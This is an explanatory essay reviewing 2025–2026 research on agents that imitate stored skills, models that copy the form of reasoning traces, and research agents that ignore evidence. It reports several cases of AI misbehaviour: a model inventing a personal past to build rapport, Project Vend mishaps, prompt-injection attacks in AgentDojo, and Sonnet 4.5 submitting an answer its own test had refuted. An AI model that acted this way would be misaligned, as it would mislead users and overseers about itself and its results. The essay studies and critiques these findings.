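In December 2025, a second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described the shop's progress under two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. It mentions the blazer incident but no repeat of it among the later mishaps, which included an attempt to make an illegal contract for onions. This is mildly encouraging, but the report covers selected incidents and doesn't count false claims.

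The habit persisted in 2026. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) measured how often a reasoning model invented a past for itself when a user described a personal experience and invited a similar response. Typical inventions were a childhood around elderly people or time volunteering on a crisis line. The model invented a past in about 40% of its turns, and in 22% when its instructions only described an ordinary assistant. An instruction stating that it had no past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction did not.

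The model could therefore leave out the invented past when the prompt reminded it of the relevant fact, but it often did not without a reminder. Imitation fits this well, because people usually answer one personal story with another. A tendency to build rapport, learned from users' approval, would produce the same result. The conversations were designed to draw out such stories, so the rates do not indicate how often a 2026 agent doing ordinary work claims to own a laptop or to have visited a supplier.

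## Agents that repeat steps from stored examples

Many agents now keep records of successful work and add them to their prompts on later tasks, so they can copy them without further training. A record may be the full log of a past run or a shorter text, usually called a skill or workflow, in which a person or language model explains how to do that kind of task.

Several agent programs share a format in which a skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the instructions if the skill seems relevant. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a model compiled from runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. To cool an item, the agent should pick it up, go to the cooling appliance, open the appliance, cool the item and take it to its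 destination.

Opening the appliance may be unnecessary. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another study of ALFWorld, reproduces notes that models had distilled from successful runs. The advice in these notes is to go to the fridge and cool the item directly. An agent that opened the fridge first would still succeed, as did the children who copied every action on the puzzle box.

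### How much stored examples help

Skills written by people usually help. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 87 tasks, with and without such skills. They rejected skills that gave away a task's answer. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models had probably learned more of the relevant procedures in training.

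When agents wrote their own skills before starting a task, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and others followed mistakes they had confidently written down. For some, writing the skills took effort away from the task. These skills weren't records of past success. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that skills created by agents can be better than none, but that human-written ones work better.

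Models can also benefit from records of other models' successful runs. Chalef and colleagues, whose company sells a service that compiles skills, had a strong model attempt a set of tasks and turned its verified runs into skills. With these skills, three weaker models scored 4.5 to 18.8 points higher on the same tasks. Most of the gain was on tasks the strong model had solved, so the experiment mainly shows that known solutions can be passed to weaker models. Full logs can help on new tasks too. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 54% to 90% when Zhang and colleagues gave it logs of other models' runs.

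### The skill imitation trap

Stored steps from a successful task can mislead an agent when a new task resembles the old one but needs a different action. Suppose an agent has a skill for cancelling a flight, and a user asks to move a flight to another day. A search for relevant skills may return the cancellation skill, whose steps include calling the cancellation tool.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, use the term "skill imitation trap" for cases in which retrieving more stored skills makes a model more confident in the wrong tool. The skills in their experiments came from model runs, so any habits the agents copied were human only indirectly, if at all.

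Lin and colleagues calculated a wrong-tool margin from the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token:

m = (highest logit for a similar but wrong tool) − (highest logit for the right tool or for calling no tool)

A margin of m means that the model assigns the wrong tool eᵐ times the probability of the best alternative. When the retrieved skills did not apply, the margin was 7.31 with no skills and 10.71 with two, an increase of 47%. The effect on behaviour may be smaller than this suggests, because at a margin of 7.31 the wrong tool is already about 1,500 times as probable, so the model would nearly always choose it even without the skills.

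The proposed remedy is to record a skill's limits as well as its goal, procedure and tools. Four extra fields describe when the skill applies, what signs suggest that it doesn't, which actions to avoid, and how to recover from a failure. A model writes these fields from logged runs, using failed runs as evidence for the last three. For the flight skill, one action to avoid might be calling the cancellation tool when the user still wants to travel.

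Including the limits reduced the margin from 10.71 to 2.26. The model still favoured the wrong tool, but only by a factor of about ten. Part of the reduction came from having more text in the prompt. Replacing the limits with irrelevant text of the same length gave a margin of 6.60, and using extra procedural text gave 5.14, so these controls produced between half and two-thirds of the reduction. The second result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that procedural text draws the model to the wrong tool, since adding more of it lowered the margin.

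To test whether the model was using the limits, Lin and colleagues blocked attention to them when the model chose a tool. They left the prompt unchanged, as in the experiment that blocked pathways in a robot arm's model. This raised the margin by 3.45 in Qwen3-8B. Blocking attention to the procedure, or to a random stretch of text of the same length, did not have this effect.

The paper reports that blocking the limits in Qwen3-8B restored 69.4% of the imitation effect, which is the difference in margin between plain skills and skills with limits. But the printed margins differ by 8.45, and the 3.45 restored is only 41% of that. Either percentage is good evidence that the limits affected the model's choice. In Qwen3-14B, the same intervention raised the preference for the wrong tool by only 0.27.

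### Results on complete tasks

Lin and colleagues then measured success on two benchmarks, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions during a conversation, and some of its tasks leave out a function or detail the model needs.

| Model | AppWorld: no memory | AppWorld: plain skills | AppWorld: skills with limits | BFCL: no memory | BFCL: plain skills | BFCL: skills with limits |
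|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 36.3% | 34.1% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 57.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 76.2% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 54.8% | 52.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% |

Plain skills helped all four models on AppWorld but slightly hurt the two smallest on BFCL. The paper's headline gain of 23.8 points on AppWorld is for skills with limits, measured against no memory. The largest gain over plain skills was 10.7 points.

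On BFCL tasks with a missing function, plain skills raised success from 45.5% to 49.0% for the 32B model and from 50.0% to 53.0% for the largest. This is surprising because these tasks should be especially likely to trigger the trap, since a similar function may be available when the right one is not. The trap was more visible in the largest model when a detail was missing, where plain skills lowered success from 44.5% to 40.0%.

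A third benchmark, AgentDojo, hides malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads. With plain skills, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.0% to 10.0% for the 8B model and from 3.8% to 6.0% for the 14B model. With limits, the share fell to 5.9% for the 8B model and 3.0% for the 14B model. But the 8B model completed 35.9% of its legitimate tasks with limits, compared with 41.0% with no memory.

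At least some of the improvement came from the hints that the full system gives after a failed step, rather than from the written limits. Without this recovery stage, the 8B model succeeded on 29.2% of AppWorld tasks, no better than it did without memory. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning. Current agents usually reason before acting, which gives them a chance to notice that a skill does not apply.

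### How turning the page became a step

A summary of a successful run can leave out the circumstances that made a step useful. Zhang and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent searches for a product, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys it. They had GPT-5.4 mini distil 128 perfect-scoring expert runs into eight workflows.

The first seven workflows describe how to search for a product, open it and select the right options. In the eighth, used when the first page of results has no plausible match, the agent keeps going to the next page until "a suitable item appears", then opens that item and buys it. The workflow does not explain what makes an item suitable or when to try another search. Turning the page had been an occasional way to reach a product, but this workflow made it a separate strategy.

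The researchers deleted only this workflow and repeated 50 shopping tasks with two models.

| Over 50 tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, all eight workflows | GPT-5.4 mini, eighth removed | GPT-5 mini, all eight workflows | GPT-5 mini, eighth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page turns | 421 | 181 | 559 | 246 |
| Searches | 81 | 142 | 117 | 183 |
| Tasks with a purchase | 14 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Fully correct purchases | 7 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

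The change in page turns is large and in the same direction for both models, so the workflow almost certainly encouraged the habit. The effect on success is less certain because the researchers ran each condition once and did not try deleting a different workflow. A paired test could compare how often the agents turn pages when a good match is on the first page and when it is on a later page.

Repeated rewriting of stored notes can spread a step to tasks that don't need it. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. Zhang and colleagues had a small model rewrite a set of notes 200 times as new runs came in. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes opened with advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. One model that used the notes succeeded on 35 tasks after 20 rewrites but only 15 after 200, the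 same number as it did without notes. The final notes had several other faults, so the lamp advice may not have caused most of the decline.

This kind of damage can occur even when the examples are correct. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 grid puzzles without memory. After ten rounds of updating its lessons one puzzle at a time, with correct solutions supplied throughout, it solved only about half the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. In a longer run, the success rate was 76.6% with the original solutions and 43.2% with lessons that the model kept rewriting.

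### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's notes may not get rid of it. Suppose the notes contain a mistaken instruction to search every cupboard before using the microwave. The agent follows it, eventually heats the food, and stores the log as a success. If somebody then deletes the instruction, a model that summarizes the log may write it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

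They tested three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary science tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and updated its memory from its own runs. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These are the final averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
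|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Logs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Logs | 53.5% |
| Logs, with temporary guidance written for the current task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better on average than none, despite the paper's title. Storing lessons alongside the logs reduced the benefit of the logs, and in one of the nine combinations the agent did worse than with no memory. The best design generated guidance from the logs when a task needed it, then discarded it. When Wang and colleagues kept this guidance for later tasks instead, the success rate fell in all four settings they tried. The smallest drop was from 96.0% to 92.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next in ALFWorld, and the largest was from 54.7% to 26.7%, for Llama-4-Scout in the same simulation.

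These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but they don't show that errors pass from old lessons to new ones. To look for this, the researchers flagged any lesson if the success rate was at least five points lower in tasks that used it than in tasks that didn't. A model wrote new lessons from earlier runs, and the researchers traced which lessons had been in the prompt during those runs. In most of the six settings, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if one of those earlier lessons had been flagged, by as much as 55 points. Difficult tasks could explain this pattern as well as inherited errors could, since they would lower the success rate for both the old and new lessons.

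A controlled test on 30 AppWorld tasks suggests that bad instructions do not always make agents fail. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with correct skills and about one fewer with incorrect ones.

### Search orders learned from expert runs

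Agents can also learn a fixed routine from training on successful runs, which leaves no stored note to delete. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on expert runs of finding an object in a simulated house. They then tested it in houses with a similar layout but with the objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had seen in training.

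Over half of the failures came in searches that followed a trained order. Bae and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent follows its training instead of adapting to what it observes. But if 84.5% of all searches follow such an order, about the same share of failures should too, even if the order does no harm. The kitchen is also a reasonable place to start looking for a mug in an unfamiliar house. A better test for harm would be to give the agent a clue that the object is elsewhere and see whether it changes course.

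An agent that had not been trained on the expert runs also searched in a limited number of ways, so fine-tuning is not the only source of the repetition. Bae and colleagues added a component that estimates where the object is likely to be and updates the estimate after each observation. This raised a fine-tuned model's success rate in ALFWorld from 81.3% to 91.7%.

### Checking whether a step still applies

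Stored examples are most reliable when the new task needs the same tools and starts from the same conditions as the old one. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that most memory systems pass on past experience without testing whether the tools and starting conditions match.

An outdated record can be worse than none, even if the agent tests it. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment that scrambled what an agent's actions did, so that old records no longer matched. Agents that adopted the records without testing them succeeded 24% of the time. With up to three small trials to check and repair the records, success rose to 70%, but agents that relied on trials alone reached 79%. The old names had led the agents with records to waste trials on actions that no longer worked. With six trials, both methods reached 100%.

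Another approach is to remove unneeded steps before storing a procedure. *Try Once, Then Optimal* (Ge, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that has to open a microwave that may be latched. The first time, the robot has to test whether the door is latched. A record of the whole run would include that test, which the robot no longer needs for this microwave. The system therefore stores only the steps that turned out to be necessary to open it.

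Across four tasks with doors, cabinets and similar objects, correct stored procedures reduced the number of operations by 16% to 30% without lowering the success rate. A vision-language model that worked out the procedures from recordings achieved 69% to 88% of that reduction. It got about 12% of the doors wrong, but the robot still opened them as reliably as before because the robot had learned to change its approach when a door did not respond as expected. The experiments assumed that each object returned to the same state between visits. If somebody might have latched the microwave since the last visit, the robot would have a reason to test the door.

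## Written reasoning that keeps its form when its content is wrong

Many language models now write out their working before they answer a hard question. This text, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a person's notes, with steps, corrections and remarks such as "wait". Users read traces to check an answer, and developers read them to monitor a model for misbehaviour. But a model that learned from worked reasoning might reproduce only the appearance of reasoning, including steps that don't help solve the problem.

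### Worked reasoning as training data

People publish solutions far more often than the scratch work behind them, so developers had to get worked reasoning from elsewhere. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources. Developers can pay people to write solutions step by step, which is expensive. They can record the operations of a conventional solving program, which works only for problems such programs can handle. Or they can have a language model write many traces and keep those that end in the right answer.

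A model can then learn by predicting each token in the traces, or through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In the published training method for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, the reward depended on the final answer and its format. A trace with a useless or mistaken step therefore scored as well as a sound one if the answer was right. Similarly, a reward based on tests does not penalize a script for including a harmless backup.

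A reasoning trace might help because of its content, as when the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it later. It might also help because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable trace. To separate these explanations, researchers damage the traces in the training data and measure any loss in the model's performance.

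### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.2% on four sets of mathematics problems. After training on 4,618 reasoning traces with correct answers, it scored 66.3%. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on damaged versions of the traces.

Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones lowered the average to 62.0%, a loss of 4.3 points. Using traces that ended in wrong answers gave 63.1%. Removing every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again" gave 63.0%, so these signs of reflection contributed little. Changes to the sequence of steps did more harm:

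| Share of steps changed | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced with steps from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| 67% | 57.2% | 53.5% | 52.0% |
| 100% | 56.1% | 49.5% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that models learn from the structure of the reasoning and that the content of each step has minimal impact. Training raised the score by only 12.1 points, so a loss of 4.3 points is more than a third of the gain. When they randomized all the digits, the average fell to 2.7%, far below every result in the table.

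Arithmetic may explain the sudden fall. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, 30% are still the original correct digits and another 7% are correct by chance. The correct digit therefore appears 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the best prediction, so a model can learn it despite the noise. If every digit is random, the model can learn only to write random numbers. The experiment shows that the model can tolerate a great deal of wrong content, but not that it can learn without any correct content.

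The models trained on damaged sequences showed more clearly that a model can copy the form of reasoning without its function. Those trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Those trained on steps from other problems wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1. The model trained with 67% of the steps deleted used words like "Wait" 45 times as often as the original model but scored slightly lower.

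These models imitated their examples accurately. The researchers had split the traces into steps wherever the text backtracked or checked itself, so a shuffled trace would usually have opened with a word like "Wait". The models learned from these examples to use the word where it had no purpose.

### Traces that belong to another maze

In ordinary prose it is often hard to say whether a step of reasoning is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this difficulty by using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search algorithm called A-star. For each cell it reaches, the algorithm computes

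f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It always explores next from the cell with the lowest f. The trace lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the candidates or finishes with it. A checking program can replay the list and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct traces. Others received the same mazes and solutions, but each paired with a trace from a different maze. The table shows how both groups did on new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

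| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 0% |

Irrelevant traces worked at least as well as correct ones and far better than no traces. On some unfamiliar mazes, they worked better than correct ones. For example, in cave-like mazes carved by a random walk, the models trained on mazes with random walls found a correct path 95.4% of the time with irrelevant traces and 62.1% with correct ones.

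When the researchers swapped a small share of the traces for irrelevant ones, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A model may learn to solve the maze without relying on its traces if they are always irrelevant, but if only some are, it may learn to rely on them and be misled.

Further training that rewarded correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. For the model trained on random walls with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed near 98%.

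### Right answers after invalid steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result for arithmetic. It used iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems that a program can check step by step. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has two walruses. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has.

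The walruses are irrelevant to the solution, which first calculates that there are 21 manatees, then 21 salivary glands per manatee, then 39 organs per manatee. All arithmetic in iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14.

The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The standard model saw only valid traces without unneeded steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

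| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

About half of the 750 invalid traces looked sound until they were compared with the problem. In one example from the study, the model added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs, but the answer was still right because both numbers were 0.

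Most of the traces that used a wrong quantity and still reached the right answer did so through this kind of luck. Of 377 such traces on problems with 23 operations, the wrong quantity led to the same value in 234, and a later multiplication by zero removed the error in 119. This would happen less often in ordinary arithmetic, because iGSM has only 23 possible values and about 15% of its answers are zero.

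Valid traces were still a good sign. From the paper's counts at 23 operations, the answer was right after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. (A valid trace can end in a wrong answer because the checker does not test how a step combines its quantities.)

Irrelevant traces could not replace real ones on these problems either. A model trained on traces from other problems answered 81.7% of familiar problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for a model trained without traces. On problems with 15 operations, it scored 19.9%, compared with 98.8% for the standard model. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the harder problems need more successive calculations than the model can do without writing them down, whereas the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout but kept the grid the same size.

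A trace can also fail every check and still contain useful content. In another version, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace, about a fifth of its text. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but scored 60.1% at 23 operations, compared with 58.0% for the standard model. In an example from a model trained with more scrambling, the unreadable opening contained two correct values, which the model used in later sentences to reach the right answer. In another example, the model took a wrong value from the scrambled opening, and its answer was wrong.

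### Learning to include unneeded steps

An earlier study of iGSM found that models wrote solutions with almost no unnecessary steps. The researchers took this as evidence that the models plan by selecting the quantities a question requires. But the training traces contained no unnecessary steps either, so the models could have been copying the traces' brevity.

To find out, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that included the working for every quantity in the problem, even those not needed to answer the question. In the example above, such a trace would include the walruses. They trained another model on 90% padded traces and 10% traces with only the needed steps.

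| Training traces | Unneeded quantities per trace, 15 operations | Traces with none, 15 operations | Traces with none, 20 operations | Traces with none, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only needed steps | 0.00 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| 90% padded | 1.20 | 73.9% | 75.2% | 77.7% |
| All padded | 2.45 | 40.2% | 50.8% | 60.9% |

The model trained only on padded traces copied the padding almost completely. At 15 operations, the problems stated an average of 2.66 quantities that the question did not need, and the model's traces included 2.45 of them. Its traces without unneeded steps came almost entirely from problems with no unneeded quantities. The model appeared to improve on harder problems because the share of such problems rose from 37.8% at 15 operations to 60.0% at 23.

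On 15-operation problems that offered unneeded quantities, the model trained on the mixture left them all out about 58% of the time, although only 10% of its training traces had done so. One possible reason is that it always wrote the most probable next token. Suppose a problem has ten needed steps in a fixed order, then a final step, and one unneeded step that can come anywhere before the final step. Of 1,000 training traces, 100 leave out the unneeded step and 900 include it at a random point, so it occurs at each of the 11 possible positions in about 82 traces. At each of the first ten positions, among traces that have not yet included the unneeded step, more continue with the next needed step than insert the unneeded one. After the ten needed steps, 100 of the remaining traces go straight to the final step and 82 insert the unneeded step. A model that always makes the likelier choice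 would therefore never include it, even though 90% of its examples did.

Always picking the most likely continuation can therefore remove a common habit as well as make one universal, as in the earlier backup example.

Padding had little effect on accuracy across the full range of familiar problems. The fully padded model scored 98.9% and the standard model 100%, so a reward for correct answers would do little to discourage padding. On the hardest problems the padded model scored higher, 68.7% against 58.0%, but two standard models trained in the same way also differed by about ten points.

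This is direct evidence that models copy unneeded steps and that the habit comes from the examples, since the task was the same in each case. The padded model may still have been able to distinguish needed steps from unneeded ones. All of its examples included every available step, so its training would have treated leaving one out as an error.

Every question in the training data asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so a model could have learned to work towards the end of the chain instead of working out what the question needed. Another experiment, closer to a paired test, kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. For example, if the question about the salt marsh asks only how many salivary glands a manatee has, the model doesn't need to work out how many organs it has.

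The standard model's training data contained no unneeded steps. On these problems, the share of its correct answers with at least one unneeded step rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems with more irrelevant statements. Across all the re-asked problems, 89% to 97% of the unneeded quantities it worked out were steps toward the original question's answer, compared with 18% to 28% of all the unneeded quantities available. The model almost never worked out unrelated quantities such as the walruses.

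Puduppully and colleagues conclude that how short the traces are depends on how the questions are posed. The pattern of unneeded steps does suggest a learned habit of continuing to the end, but a weak one. Nearly every correct solution to the original question includes the steps that only that question needs, and at most about one in ten correct solutions still includes them after the question changes. Treating those steps as the feature gives an R of roughly 0.9 or more. These figures count only correct answers, so the habit could be more common among wrong ones. The researchers did not report the same test for the padded models.

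### Two views of imitated reasoning

Kambhampati's group, which ran the maze study and contributed to the iGSM one, applies the term "cargo cult" to people rather than models. Citing Feynman, the group argues that crediting a model's success to thinking because its text looks like thought may be a "cargo cult explanation". The traces may resemble reasoning "in syntax only", and making them look more human may give users false confidence in wrong answers.

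They propose that a trace is simply extra text that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | task + trace) > P(correct answer | task)

The trace can satisfy this condition without meaning anything to a person. Kambhampati's group cites research in which adding text that made no sense to people bypassed models' safeguards. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling words to jog one's memory. The group accepts that traces can have meaning but denies that they must.

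The group also objects to treating "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. When a person says it, something has changed in their mind, but a model that has just written it only has one more token to read. This objection proves less than it seems to, because a model that writes that there are 21 manatees also only gains more text to read, and its next calculation needs that text.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that imitation can itself amount to reasoning. In their account, models learn reasoning as a behaviour, first imitating people thinking aloud and then learning to use their own text to try out approaches, find errors and revise. If this process solves new problems, Kempt and Lavie count it as reasoning, though a brittle form that lacks common sense and experience of the world. They cite a theoretical result that transformers, the networks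 behind these models, can solve a larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps. That result is evidence that the steps are useful, but it does not depend on anyone else being able to read them.

Both views can be right about the same model. Kempt and Lavie ask what counts as reasoning, while Kambhampati's main point is that the text may not record how the model reached its answer. A pupil who has learned long division by rote is still dividing, as long as each line uses the result of the one before. Neither "mere form" nor "a record of thought" describes the written steps of both the arithmetic models and the maze models. The arithmetic models needed content from their earlier steps to solve long problems, whereas the maze models did well even when their steps had no relevant content.

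### From small models to large ones

The maze and iGSM models are tiny by current standards, and each learned a single artificial task from scratch. Kambhampati and colleagues defend such models as the equivalent of biology's fruit flies, simple enough to examine fully. But a large model has learned from vast amounts of human writing before it trains on any traces, so it may connect the words of a trace with their meaning in ways that a maze model cannot. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely consistent results when they trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes, but this only partly addresses the concern, because the task was still artificial. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to the leading systems is unwarranted.

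Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a prominent critique of AI reasoning by Apple researchers was wrong and reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, so it had no written solution to copy. Even so, a correct proof does not show which parts of the model's reasoning trace contributed to it.

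Quanta Magazine also describes a 2025 study of leading open models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in the models' reasoning traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Some of these steps may be habits copied from worked examples. Others may be checks that found no error, which would also leave the answer unchanged. To tell them apart, researchers could insert a mistake before such a step and see whether the model corrects it.

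## Research agents that gather evidence and do not use it

A check or experiment contributes to an answer only if a bad result would change that answer. Research agents now run simulations, request measurements and propose explanations, and their logs can look like a scientist's notebook. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the evidence in such logs affected the agents' conclusions.

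The study tested agents in eight scientific domains. Four mainly require following a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict a material's properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require inquiry, with the agent having to identify a molecule from its spectra, find out which metal ions are in a solution, or work out a hidden network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls in between.

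The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b each in two agent programs, or scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single text, while in the other scaffold it calls tools through a structured interface. Over more than 25,000 runs, the best agents earned nearly full marks on procedures with detailed guidance, but none reached 60% on the broadest versions of the molecule and ion tasks. The model's reasoning ability, which the researchers measured with separate questions, explained 41.4% of the variation in success that they could account for, and the choice of scaffold explained 1.5%.

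### Turning a log into a graph

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 of the ReAct runs in two passes. In the first, it read overlapping stretches of 20 messages and gave each step a label, supported by a quotation:

- A hypothesis is a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise.
- A test is an action that seeks information.
- Evidence is whatever a tool returns.
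- A judgement is an interpretation of evidence.
- A commitment is a decision to stick with an answer that the evidence does not fully support.

In the second pass, the labeller drew arrows between the steps. An arrow could lead from a hypothesis to a test of it, from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a judgement based on it. Other arrows marked evidence or a judgement as contradicting a hypothesis. The paper also lists "update" as a kind of step, but the labelling instructions treat it as an arrow from an old hypothesis to its replacement.

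A program then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. Evidence counts as unused if it informs nothing later in the graph, and a hypothesis counts as untested if no arrow connects it to a test. If a graph has no update arrow, the agent never revised a belief.

| Share of runs with the pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
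| A claim left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Some figures in the text of the paper's appendix conflict with those in the table, such as revision after refutation in only 4% of Sonnet 4.5's runs. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because their averages across the three models are close to the overall results.

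Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the task requires. In every group of domains, agents ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 10% of runs or fewer, and making a task broader did not change the mix of reasoning patterns.

### A refuted answer that the agent submitted anyway

In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. To test this, it simulated the ester's spectrum. An isopropyl group contains two identical methyl groups with three hydrogen atoms each, so the simulation showed a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm. The real compound had a signal at almost the same position, 1.43 ppm, but from only three hydrogens.

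The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then looked up a structure's molecular formula. In its last message, it wrote that simulations are approximations and can contain errors, listed four features of the spectra that supported its proposal, and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

In the graph, an arrow marks the agent's judgement as contradicting its hypothesis, but no arrow leads to a new hypothesis, and the final step is a commitment. The agent's excuse was poor, because a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the structure itself. One of the four supposedly supporting features, a signal split into four peaks, was further evidence against the answer, because a hydrogen next to a single methyl group produces that pattern. The agent had chosen a good test and at first read it correctly,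 but the result did not change what it submitted.

Another run comes closer to mere imitation of research. Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 possible structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the correct one, and wrote that it was looking at the list. It then tested methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which cannot have been a valid entry on the list because its formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂.

### What the percentages measure

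The 68% figure doesn't mean that agents ignored most of their evidence, because a run counts as having evidence not taken up if even one result goes unused. An agent that makes 20 observations and has a 95% chance of using each one would still leave at least one unused in 64% of runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Agents that gather more evidence are also more likely to be counted, which may be why Sonnet 4.5, the best performer and the one that tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest rate.

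The labelling rules count every tool output as evidence, apparently even a message that a file has been saved. Such messages are common in routine work and seldom need interpretation, which could help explain why unused evidence appeared in 82% of runs on procedural tasks, 66% on synthesis planning and 60% on tasks that required inquiry. Agents may also have paid more attention to evidence where it mattered more, which would count against the claim that they reason the same way everywhere.

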